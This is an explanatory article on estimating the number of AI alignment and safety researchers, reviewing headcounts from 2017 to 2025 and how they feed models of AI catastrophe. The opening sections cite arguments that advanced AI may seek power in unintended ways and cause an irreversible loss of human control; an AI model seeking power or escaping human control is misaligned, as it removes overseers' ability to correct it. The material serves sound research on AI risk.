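# Projected growth of the alignment research workforce as an input to catastrophe models

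## Why a catastrophe model needs a count of researchers

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Few people do it for a living, but their number has grown quickly since about 2020, and analysts have projected that growth to the end of the decade. Their projections have become an input to models of AI catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Some of these models compare the amount of alignment research that people will have finished by the arrival date with the amount needed to prevent the catastrophe. The arrival date is the year in which someone builds AI capable enough to cause the catastrophe. The amount finished by then depends on how many researchers there are now, how fast their number is growing and how many years remain.

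### Why research before the arrival date might matter

The case for worrying rests on the claim that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, includes among his premises that it will be much harder to build advanced systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reaches the same conclusion by counting the problems a developer has to solve. A developer who wants a safe system has to work out how to align it as well as how to build it, so a careless developer who skips alignment may well finish earlier in a race.

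*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model from Carlsmith that tracks two kinds of progress. Overall AI research advances the capability frontier, which is how powerful the best systems are. Technical safety research extends the safety range, which is roughly the level of capability that developers know how to handle safely. The danger begins when the frontier moves beyond the safety range. A race shortens the time that systems spend at each level of capability. Many safety methods work only over a limited range of capabilities, so researchers get less time to develop the methods each level requires. Competition also draws people away from safety work, so a race leaves fewer people to do that work in less time.

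*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee alignment, and that alignment would not be enough even if somebody could. On that view, a projection of the workforce is irrelevant because no amount of research would make AI safe. The models below all assume instead that research lowers the risk, but they differ on how much.

### What the counts cover

Most published headcounts cover technical AI safety, which is broader than alignment research. It also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do), robustness (keeping a model's behaviour reliable in unfamiliar conditions) and related technical work. Some headcounts also include governance research, which deals with laws, standards and companies' internal rules.

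Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated the total at about 400. Roughly three quarters did technical safety research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy. Alignment researchers in the strict sense are some part of the roughly 300 people in technical safety.

The boundaries of the field depend on who draws them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a language model to sort papers on AI safety and reliability into eight clusters, including alignment, testing and evaluation, policy and governance, and bias. Many safety headcounts would leave out work on bias. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), many safety researchers would agree in principle that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to the field, but in practice they treat some such projects as marginal or outside it.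 A count that followed the principle would be much larger than one that followed the practice.

Researchers disagree even about what the narrow term "alignment" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme, and argue that an intervention can serve one of them while setting another back. A headcount adds all three groups together as if their work served the same goal.

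How much the mismatch distorts a forecast depends on whether the mix of work is stable. If alignment researchers always made up half of the technical safety workforce, the published figures would be twice as high as they should be for a model that counts only alignment researchers, but the growth rate would be right because both groups would grow at the same rate. If evaluations or interpretability have grown faster than the rest, the growth rate is wrong too, and the error gets bigger with every projected year.

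### Headcount, researcher-years and cumulative effort

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work, so two researchers who each spend half their week on safety make one FTE. A headcount is the estimated number of FTEs in the field at one date. One FTE does one researcher-year of research per year, and cumulative effort is the total researcher-years done up to a given date.

Headcount is the rate at which the field's cumulative effort grows. A field of 100 researchers adds 100 researcher-years every year, so at a constant size it has done 300 after three years and 600 after six. A catastrophe model needs the cumulative total, because a method worked out five years ago still helps, but the surveys give only headcount, at a handful of dates.

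Adding researcher-years together treats them as equally valuable, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. McAleese expects work done close to the arrival date to be more useful because researchers will then be experimenting on something like the systems that matter. He also notes that a larger field can work on parts of a problem in parallel, though each person may get less done as the field grows. Cook and Corlouer (2022) assume in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* that old research loses value as the dominant kind of AI changes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks.) A model could include these effects as weights on researcher-years, but nobody has measured the weights, and most simple calculations set them to one.

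### From a headcount to a probability

The full calculation has five steps.

1. A headcount fixes the size of the field at a recent date.
2. A growth rate, fitted to several headcounts, carries that size forward.
3. An arrival date sets where the projection stops.
4. Adding up the researcher-years as far as that date gives the cumulative effort.
5. An assumption about how much effort safety requires turns the total into a probability of catastrophe.

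The required effort in the last step is an unknown number of researcher-years. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) offers a way to reason without knowing that number. If the problem could as easily take 1,000 researcher-years as 10,000 or 100,000, then going from 1,000 to 2,000 is about as likely to meet the requirement as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The chance of success then rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort. Each doubling adds about the same chance of success, and one more researcher-year adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort people will have made by the time they need the solution. Effort can be measured in researcher-years or dollars, and Cotton-Barratt weighted it by relevance.

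His paper also contains an early example of a conclusion that depends on projected effort. Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving in the fifty years after that. The comparison depended partly on how many times more work the problem would receive in total if AI came late. Five researchers at the institute guessed 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. With the median guess of 10, and median guesses for the other terms, extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one. Changing only this guess from 10 to 1.4 makes it less than half as valuable.

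A second version of Cotton-Barratt's model assumed that work on each problem grows exponentially until people need the answer. Extra work today then increases all the work that follows. The ranking reversed in this version too, with later scenarios about 50% more valuable than earlier ones. He thought the assumption was probably unrealistic because growth might level off. The headcount projections depend on the same assumption.

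McAleese's model has no explicit count of researchers. He put the risk at 50 percent if somebody had built superintelligent AI in 2022, though he called this figure very uncertain. He guessed that each year of alignment research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. He says the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers, diminishing returns and the changing difficulty of the work, and guesses that together they make progress roughly linear. If the field grows while the yearly gain stays constant, each researcher-year must reduce the risk by less than the one before. That may be true, but it is a strong assumption, and an explicit headcount would at least make it visible.

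In Cook and Corlouer's model, funders' spending builds up a stock of research, which includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers, and a stock of influence over AI developers. Together these determine how prepared the world is in any given year. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so early and late gains add little and gains in the middle add a lot. Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the model multiplies the chance that it arrives in each year by the chance of success in that year and adds up the products. For the third step, this reflects the uncertainty better than picking a single date, though it needs a probability distribution over arrival dates as an input.

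Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures safety effort by the share of a laboratory's computing power that goes to safety research, rather than by the number of researchers, over a period in which AI systems already do much of the research. In his scenario the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as a regulator would allow, so safety knowledge has to halve the danger nearly six times. With all computing power on the task, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17. The 2.9-month figure comes from fitting the model to other forecasters' judgments. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and every model that counts people has the same gap. For the years up to 2025, people are still the more practical unit, because organisations publish staff lists and papers carry authors' names,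 while laboratories rarely disclose how they divide their computing power.

The arrival date is partly a matter of choice, so the count of researchers can also help in judging whether to delay it. McAleese estimates that a year's delay would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point and raise the yearly risks from causes such as asteroids and nuclear war by about 0.003 points, though he thinks dangerous new technologies could change that comparison. Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence would be best for people now alive. In models that include safety progress, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that for many settings it is best to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. The value of a pause depends on what researchers can get done during it, and so partly on how many there are.

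### Headcounts made for another purpose

Most of the people who counted safety researchers wanted to know how neglected the problem was, not to build catastrophe models. The charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, published Hilton's figure under the heading "Neglectedness estimate". The reasoning assumes the same 1/x diminishing returns as Cotton-Barratt's model. If that holds, one more person adds ten times as much to a problem that will receive 4,000 researcher-years as to one that will receive 40,000, so somebody choosing a career wants to know how crowded each field is.

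A rough count is enough to show that the field is small. Hilton's 90 percent interval ran from 200 to 1,000 people, and either figure is tiny by the standards of most sciences. A model that projects the field forward needs a more precise count. At a given growth rate, future effort is proportional to the starting headcount, so the high end of the interval gives five times as much total effort as the low end. If each doubling of effort brings the same improvement, the two ends differ by more than two doublings' worth of improvement, even with the same growth rate and dates.

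A count made to measure neglect also describes only the present. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a forum post that estimates how much risk each researcher removes, argued that the current number of researchers probably understates how many people will end up working on the problem, given the new public attention and the support of prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The commenter also saw the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable foundation had funded work on AI risk, as a reason to expect slower growth. Both considerations affect the growth rate, which an analyst has to estimate separately, usually from a few counts that different people made in different ways.

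Two questions remain about any probability that comes out of the chain. The first is how much it depends on the arrival date. In a growing field, the last few years before arrival contain a large share of all the work, so moving the date by three or four years could matter more than any correction to the headcount. The second is how far the headcounts can be trusted, which depends on whom they miss, whom they wrongly include, and whether a count from 2020 and one from 2025 measure the same thing.

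## Headcount estimates from 2017 to 2025 and how they were made

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so every published headcount is an estimate. Until 2022 most were round-number guesses by people who knew the field well. Stephen McAleese then listed the organisations and added up their staff, publishing a first count in September 2022 and a second in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). 80,000 Hours' current problem profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, gives the highest recent figure, a few thousand people working on major AI risks.

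Some of these figures are snapshots, estimated from information available at the time, and others are backcasts, reconstructed later for a past year. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, a snapshot that Gavin Leech quotes in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. In 2022, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a backcast of about 30 researchers in the field in 2017.

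The main published figures, in order of the date they describe, are these:

| Date | Who estimated it | Number | Range | Coverage and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours, at the time | under 100 | none | people working on making AI safe |
| 2017 | Todd, in 2022 | about 30 | none | researchers, from memory |
| 2020 | *Vox* | about 50 | none | full-time technical researchers |
| 2021 | a presentation | under 100 | none | full-time technical alignment researchers |
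| 2022 | a post on the EA Forum | 100 to 200 | none | full-time technical researchers |
| 2022 | a post on LessWrong | about 150 | none | full-time technical researchers |
| 2022 | Todd | 100, later 300 | none | ten groups of ten, later revised |
| 2022 | 80,000 Hours | about 300 | 100 to 1,500 (90%) | everyone reducing existential risk from AI, from the AI Watch database |
| September 2022 | McAleese | 277 technical, 86 non-technical | 99 to 558, 41 to 203 | list of organisations |
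| December 2022 | Hilton, for 80,000 Hours | about 400 | 200 to 1,000 (90%) | average of three estimates |
| September 2025 | McAleese | 604 technical, about 500 non-technical | none | longer list of organisations |
| Early 2026 | 80,000 Hours | a few thousand | none | major AI risks, a judgement |

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Much of the early writing on AI risk appeared on LessWrong, another discussion site.

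### The early guesses

Most of the estimates before McAleese's come with little explanation of how they were made. Todd reached 100 by multiplying about ten groups by about ten researchers each, and posted the figure on Twitter to counter the idea that AI safety had as many people as it needed. He later explained that he had made the estimate off the top of his head and missed the last year of growth. He revised it to 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

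One of the figures McAleese collected before making his own count looks out of line with the rest. It has 450 of about 2,000 highly engaged members of the effective altruism movement working on AI safety in 2021, while the presentation from the same year put full-time technical alignment researchers at fewer than 100. Both can be right, since the 450 could include policy analysts, event organisers and part-time students. But anyone who took 450 as the size of the field in 2021 and McAleese's 277 as its size in 2022 would conclude that it had shrunk.

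### The AI Watch database and Hilton's average

80,000 Hours got its first systematic estimate, the 300 people in the table, from AI Watch, a public database that links people and organisations to research agendas in AI safety. The database depends on volunteers. Its maintainer, Issa Rice, last updated it in June 2024 and has asked for money and for people to enter data for little or no pay.

In December 2022 Benjamin Hilton raised the charity's figure from 300 to about 400 by combining three estimates he had made. He said the change came from a better estimate, not from any notable growth in the field.

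- From AI Watch, he looked at how many staff and researchers the database recorded for each organisation and judged how many worked directly on the risk. This gave an average of 196 FTEs in technical safety and 151 in governance and strategy.
- From Leech's work on academics in neighbouring fields, he took the proportion of computer science research that bears on the problem and adjusted it to his own definitions. This gave 580 and 100.
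- From McAleese's first count, with small changes to the categories, he got 267 and 81.

Hilton then took the geometric mean of the three estimates in each category (the cube root of their product), which keeps one high estimate from dominating. This gave about 312 technical and 107 non-technical people, or roughly 400 in all. An ordinary average of the technical figures would have been 348. Leech's method produces by far the largest number because it includes academics who would not describe themselves as AI safety researchers. He was confident that their contribution was notable but had little confidence in the specific estimates.

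Hilton spent about two days on his estimate of 400, judging that more work would not improve it enough to change anyone's decision. McAleese's count is one of its three inputs, so agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for either.

### McAleese's count of September 2022

McAleese defined AI safety as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, which left out research on bias and on the safety of self-driving cars. He counted research scientists, engineers and analysts as researchers and measured their numbers in full-time equivalents (FTEs). For each organisation he used, in order of reliability, web pages naming its research staff, answers from people who worked there, the names on its publications, and LinkedIn employee counts.

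Large companies were the hardest to count, because few of their staff work on safety and they do not publish a list of those who do. He collected the publications DeepMind had tagged as safety work and counted the distinct authors. For OpenAI, he identified the safety publications by hand before counting authors. He estimated 20 people at each company, with a range of 5 to 60 for DeepMind and 5 to 50 for OpenAI. For Anthropic, he estimated 15, with a range of 5 to 40, and noted that his confidence was low.

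The largest row was "Other", with 80 people, or 29 percent of the technical total. McAleese first counted everyone who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment. A reader pointed out that about half of its most prominent recent authors already appeared in the table under their employers. McAleese then looked up every author from the previous six months and kept those who worked at none of the listed organisations. These included independent researchers, trainees in mentoring programmes, and master's and doctoral students. His range for the row was 15 to 150.

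The total range of 99 to 558 comes from adding up the low ends and the high ends of all 22 rows separately. It is right only if every row is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and the range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. The right width is probably between the two, because some errors would affect many rows together. For instance, too generous a definition of "researcher" would inflate every row.

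The non-technical figure of 86 is less certain, because McAleese spent less effort on it and thought the work was harder to define. In an early draft he counted 93 people, and one reader who checked several of the organisations arrived at about 55.

### The count of September 2025

For the second count, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, also shared data with him. McAleese then looked at each organisation's team page, its LinkedIn entry and the people behind its publications, and made what he called an intuitive guess at its headcount. For the large AI companies, he looked at their research agendas and publications and tried to count teams that worked on safety full time, such as Google DeepMind's interpretability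 team.

This count has no range or confidence rating for any row, so it looks more exact than the first, even though its author estimated it in much the same way.

McAleese published it on the EA Forum and LessWrong, with different totals. The EA Forum version lists 645 technical FTEs, 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025, while the LessWrong version lists 629 and 604. The difference comes from Apart Research, which runs short research events and supports new researchers. The earlier table listed it twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, until a reader noticed. The corrected table lists it once, with 30. This lowered the total by 16 rather than 20 because the original rows added up to 649, not 645. The foot of the corrected table still shows 645, though its rows add up to 629.

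The largest rows in the corrected version are:

| Organisation | Type of work on McAleese's list | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK government) | evaluations | 50 |
| Anthropic | interpretability | 40 |
| METR | evaluations | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | miscellaneous | 30 |
| Apart Research | miscellaneous | 30 |
| Goodfire | interpretability | 29 |
| MATS | miscellaneous | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | miscellaneous | 20 |
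| Apollo Research | evaluations | 19 |
| Constellation | miscellaneous | 18 |

These ten account for 287 of the 604 people, or nearly half, so an error in one of them matters far more than an error in one of the many groups of three to five. McAleese gave each organisation a single category, which makes the list a poor guide to how many people work on each kind of problem. For example, all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers.

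### One organisation through both counts

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, appears in both datasets. In 2022 its website listed 40 people: 2 researchers, 6 research fellows, 21 graduate students and 11 interns. One reader of McAleese's post found perhaps six people there, including Russell, doing work that he recognised as alignment research. McAleese regarded the students and interns as researchers but doubted that all of them worked there full time, and he had probably already counted some of them among the Alignment Forum authors. McAleese lowered his estimate from 30 to 25, with a range of 5 to 50.

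In 2025 he put CHAI at 10. A researcher at the centre replied that the figure was far too low and estimated 18 technical FTEs.

A change in how students are counted is enough to produce the whole 60 percent fall in CHAI's staff that appears over three years between the two datasets, though the centre may have shrunk somewhat. For 2022 alone, careful estimates of its headcount could range from 6 to 40, depending mostly on how they treat students. This problem is more common with academic groups than with companies, because students do so much of the groups' research.

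### What changed between the two counts

The technical headcount rose from 277 to 604, a factor of 2.2. Matching the two lists name by name shows where the increase came from. The figures in the last column come from the corrected version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

| Group | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 organisations on both lists and still active in 2025 | 164 | 215 |
| Organisations on the 2022 list that had closed or dropped off by 2025 | 33 | none |
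| "Other" researchers | 80 | no such row |
| Organisations with a founding date of 2022 or earlier that the 2022 list lacks | none | 151 |
| Organisations with a founding date of 2023 or later that the 2022 list lacks | none | 238 |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

The 16 organisations on both lists grew by 31 percent in total. All of the net growth came from Anthropic, which went from 15 to 40 people, and Apart Research, which went from 4 to 30. The other fourteen had a total of 145 people in both years. Some of them grew, such as the academic David Krueger's group, and others shrank, such as CHAI, the Center for AI Safety and, on these figures, OpenAI.

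New organisations account for the largest part of the increase. Their 238 people are good evidence of real growth, though some presumably moved from organisations on the first list.

The 151 people in the fourth row are harder to interpret. According to McAleese's dates, their organisations existed by the end of 2022, but his first list had no rows for them. These organisations include the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20 people, founded in 2018), Constellation, MATS and Sharon Li's research group at the University of Wisconsin. Some of them may have been tiny in 2022, and the first count would have included some of their people under "Other", as it did the trainees at MATS. Vincent Conitzer's group of 8 is probably the Carnegie Mellon laboratory listed with 3 people in the first count. Even so, a good part of the 151 comes from a longer search and a broader idea of what belongs on the list.

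The categories reflect the broader idea of technical AI safety. The 2025 list has five AI security organisations with 21 people between them, while the first list had none. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, was counted as entirely non-technical in 2022 and now has 5 people in the technical list and 20 in the non-technical one. The three evaluations organisations all date from 2023 and together have 100 people, a sixth of the total. Evaluating models for dangerous capabilities clearly belongs to technical AI safety, but much of this work measures a danger without removing it, so a catastrophe model that uses researcher-years of alignment research as an input should not give all 100 people full weight.

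Dropping the "Other" row has the opposite effect. The row held 80 people in 2022, but in 2025 McAleese listed only a few individuals by name, such as the independent researcher Steven Byrnes. If independent researchers still number in the dozens, as seems likely, the 2025 count misses most of them. When a reader raised the wider problem of people who do safety work outside specialist organisations, McAleese said he might add a row for them.

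The non-technical count changed even more, from 86 to about 500. In 2022 McAleese counted research on governance, policy and strategy. The 2025 list includes advocacy groups such as Pause AI, with 20 people, and government bodies such as the European AI Office, with 50. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge went from 4 to 25, but it probably did not grow sixfold, since in 2022 he counted only the few people there whose work concerned catastrophic risk.

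### Backcasts from the 2025 dataset

McAleese also used each dataset to estimate the size of the field in earlier years. In 2022 he assumed that every organisation had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. The 2025 dataset therefore shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in every year since its founding in 2010.

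The second assumption raises the estimates for past years. Adding up the rows by founding date gives 110 technical FTEs for 2017, where Todd remembered 30; 154 for 2020, where *Vox* gave 50; and 386 for 2022, where McAleese counted 277 at the time. A reader who was around the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high.

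The two assumptions can give headcounts for the same year that differ by more than a factor of two. For 2016, the first dataset gives fewer than 50 people and the second gives more than 100. A growth rate fitted to the 2025 curve is based on founding dates and present-day staff numbers, and the only real observation of the field's size is the last point. The 2022 count is better evidence of the field's size in 2022 than the 2025 curve is, despite its narrower scope.

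The longer list still affects the comparison. If the 2022 figure were 386, the field would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 by 2025 instead of 2.2. The true factor is probably between the two, because many of the older organisations were smaller in 2022 than they are now.

### Figures since 2022 that nobody counted

In March 2024, between the two counts, an EA Forum user named Vaipan asked whether anyone had recalculated the old figure of 400, given the many new organisations. McAleese answered by applying his model's 28 percent annual growth rate to that figure for a year and a half, which gives about 580. He suspected the true number was higher because safety work in universities had probably grown faster than the new organisations. His estimate was reasonable for its purpose, but it is a projection from 2022, so fitting a growth rate to it would only recover the 28 percent he assumed.

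The figures since the second count are also judgements. 80,000 Hours cites McAleese's total of 1,100 but thinks it may be an undercount, because it includes only organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. The charity's own estimate of a few thousand covers people working on all major AI risks, including misuse, and not all of them focus on power-seeking AI. Its profile still gives 300 for 2022, which Hilton replaced with 400 in December 2022. Dividing a few thousand by 300 would give tenfold growth, but most of that would come from changes in definition.

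Todd gave a similar figure when a reader of his newsletter asked how many people work on these risks. From knowing the organisations, he was fairly confident that the number for misalignment was "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, but that they had not been published. A 2026 count of staff at the AI laboratories covers only part of the field.

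BlueDot Impact's training figures give a rough check on McAleese's total of 1,100 people. BlueDot has run AI safety courses since 2021 and has reached more than 7,000 people, and according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. That would be about nine in ten of McAleese's total, from one course provider with seven staff. It is hard to believe that so few people entered the field any other way. Either McAleese's total is well short of the number of people with such jobs, or BlueDot's figure includes many jobs he would not have counted, such as operations and recruitment. Both are probably true to some extent, and the second would make his headcount look too small even if he had missed no researchers.

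## Who the headcounts miss and who they wrongly include

McAleese's total for 2025 leaves out people who do safety research outside the organisations on his list, and it includes some staff at those organisations who do other work. Most of the evidence suggests that the total is too low, but the size of the undercount depends heavily on what counts as safety work.

### Researchers at universities and in China

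A researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley group, raised the main objection on the EA Forum. He said that McAleese had counted people working at AI safety organisations, and that many more people work on AI safety. He could vouch for this in academic technical research, his own area, and expected it to hold elsewhere. He agreed that some employees of safety organisations do other work, but expected the count to miss more people than it wrongly included.

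McAleese accepted the point and said his count would miss, for example, a language model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods. The CHAI researcher replied that he also meant people who work more or less entirely on safety but don't use the label or belong to a safety organisation. Each of them would add a whole FTE to the count, while a part-timer would add only a fraction.

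He gave only one figure, 18 FTEs at his own centre, CHAI, where McAleese had estimated 10. The corrected table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has 15 rows for university groups or individual academics, totalling 126 people. If McAleese had underestimated all of them by the same proportion as CHAI, the correction would add about 100 people. One group is weak evidence for that, and the correction would still leave out every university group missing from the table.

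The CHAI researcher also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list has one clearly Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's group of 10 at Peking University. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research worldwide, trained a machine learning model to pick out safety articles from a large collection of academic papers. According to ETO, authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772 English-language safety articles between 2019 and 2024, 12 percent of the world total, while authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829, or 21 percent. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences came second and third among all organisations, behind Carnegie Mellon, but neither is on McAleese's technical list.

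If Chinese groups employed 12 percent of the world's technical safety researchers, the list would need about 70 more people. This estimate is rough because ETO defines safety very broadly and its data omit articles published only in Chinese. The trend may matter more than the number, since China's output of safety articles grew 365 percent over the period while America's grew 66 percent. A list made up mostly of Western organisations may therefore be missing a larger share of the field each year.

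### The large AI companies

The 2025 table lists 85 safety researchers: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Several readers thought these figures were too low, and one believed Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese had counted only full-time teams. He acknowledged that he might have missed recent growth and that many other staff might sometimes work on safety, which would raise the effective number significantly.

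Six months later, a Bloomberg column by Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a much larger figure, though it argued that the companies employ few people to make AI safe. According to the column's text in Mint, the companies had declined to give Olson staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. The firm identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees, but more than four times McAleese's 85.

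Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. Glass.ai included work on security, on preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis, and on aligning AI with human values. It also included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws in a company's systems. McAleese would have left out many of these people. The Glass.ai figure also covers a fourth company and a later date, by which time the safety teams had probably grown.

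Three of the companies said the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that all its key teams work on safety and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its employees work mainly on making advanced AI less dangerous. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and still expanding, and Google DeepMind said its safety team was extensive and spread across the company. None of the three gave its own number, and xAI didn't respond. The replies are weak evidence, because each company gains from appearing to employ more safety staff and nobody outside can check. But scraping public profiles misses people, as Olson acknowledged, so Anthropic may well be right that 119 is too low on Glass.ai's wide definition.

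As a count of technical safety researchers, 373 is probably too high and 85 too low. Replacing McAleese's 40 for Anthropic with 119 would raise his technical total from 604 to 683. Replacing all 85 with 373 would raise it from 604 to 892, an increase of nearly half.

### Staff who do other work, trainees and repeated entries

Some errors inflate the count. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence pointed out that its work covers AI governance, ethics and the humanities, and guessed that about a quarter of its 25 people in McAleese's non-technical list work on the governance of highly advanced AI. The researcher expected similar overcounting at other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese said he might have overestimated in some cases and could lower the figure.

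The same question arose in 2022 about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. A reader of McAleese's first count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, commented that they had heard on good authority that well under ten of the center's researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept his estimate of 10, citing a core group of about five, another 20 to 30 researchers, and more than 20 publications that year, about half of them on AI governance. By 2025 he had raised it to 20. These errors affect the non-technical total far more than the technical total, which is the relevant figure for a model of alignment research.

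Trainees complicate the technical total. The mentoring programme MATS had about 6 mentors and 31 fellows in summer 2022, according to a reader of the first count. Most of the mentors have jobs elsewhere, so an analyst who lists MATS and their employers separately can count them twice. If each fellow spends three months on the programme, 31 fellows do about 8 researcher-years of work. In 2025 McAleese counted 20 people at MATS without separating staff from fellows.

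Like MATS, four other organisations on the 2025 list train, host or bring together researchers: Apart Research, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety and a student team at Harvard. Together the five account for 83 people, about one in seven of the technical total. Some of those people may also be counted under another employer, and some probably organise programmes instead of doing research. Nobody has published a breakdown, so the overcount could be anything from a handful to several dozen. Correcting the double entry for Apart Research removed 16 people, fewer than the upper end of that range.

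### How many people work on alignment itself

The count is much smaller still if it includes only people trying to solve alignment for very advanced AI. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) claimed in *PSA*, a June LessWrong post, that almost nobody was doing this. They wrote it after talking to someone who assumed that a large fraction of the safety community worked directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Neither works on alignment, and they said they were not criticising people who work on other things.

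*PSA* gives no number. It lists the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered people at universities or working independently, and probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent. The authors put most other safety work in an indirect category, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities, risk assessment, policy and control (methods for using an AI safely even if it is misaligned). They later added a note saying the original title was unnecessarily provocative and that they didn't have strong views on where to draw the line.

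One commenter replied that "a few hundred people" do research that counts as direct alignment work, citing techniques for supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check, research on how training generalises, interpretability, and tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. The disagreement is about whether methods that work on today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. The commenter thought many of the lessons would, but agreed that too few people study methods meant to work at any level of capability. Others thought that aligning a superintelligence is so different that work on current systems reveals little about it. A reader asked why the post included DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AIs argue opposing sides for a judge, since debate cannot scale indefinitely either.

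McAleese's 2025 table gives rough headcounts for both readings. The organisations it classes under agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) or theoretical safety research have 12 people in total. Adding the DeepMind researchers and scattered individuals might bring this to a few dozen. The rows for interpretability, language model safety and reinforcement learning safety list 233 people, which fits the commenter's "few hundred". So between about 2 and 40 percent of the technical headcount works on alignment, depending on whether research on current models counts. That range is wider than the one from any of the counting errors.

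### Counts of papers and authors

Counting papers provides a check that doesn't depend on a list of organisations. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model assigned each paper to one class based on its title and abstract. The safety class covered research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Ethics was a separate class, as was work on making narrower systems robust or explaining their decisions.

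Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Because the conferences also accepted almost three times as many papers, the yearly number of safety papers grew more than 35-fold, from about 35 to nearly 1,300. Silva wanted to show that the usual definition of safety leaves out harms such as racial discrimination, which are classified under ethics instead. She stresses that the definitions were the main design decision in the analysis.

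Estimating the number of researchers from the number of papers requires a guess at how much work each paper takes. At one researcher-year per paper, about 1,300 people produced the safety papers of 2025, roughly twice McAleese's technical total. At half a researcher-year per paper, the two figures nearly agree. The paper count leaves out workshop papers, blog posts, internal reports and rejected work, so the comparison gives some support to the idea that McAleese's total is too low, but it can't establish this because nobody has measured the time per paper.

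McAleese's 2025 dataset gives 154 people for 2020, so the headcount grew about fourfold while the number of safety papers grew more than 35-fold. Part of the explanation may be that safety researchers used to publish on forums and now publish more at conferences. Researchers already studying interpretability or robustness may also have moved to more capable language models, which would bring the same kind of work under Silva's definition. In that case, the number of safety papers could grow much faster than the number of people with relevant skills.

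ETO used a much broader definition and found about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. The yearly number grew 312 percent over the period. McAleese's 2025 dataset gives 134 people for 2018 and 522 for 2023, so both measures roughly quadrupled. The match is probably luck, because his estimates for past years assume each organisation's size stayed constant, and because a field that publishes thousands of articles a year must include far more people than he lists. ETO's definition deliberately covers anything close to safety, and its classifier sometimes picks up papers that don't belong. ETO points out that there is no generally accepted standard to check the results against.

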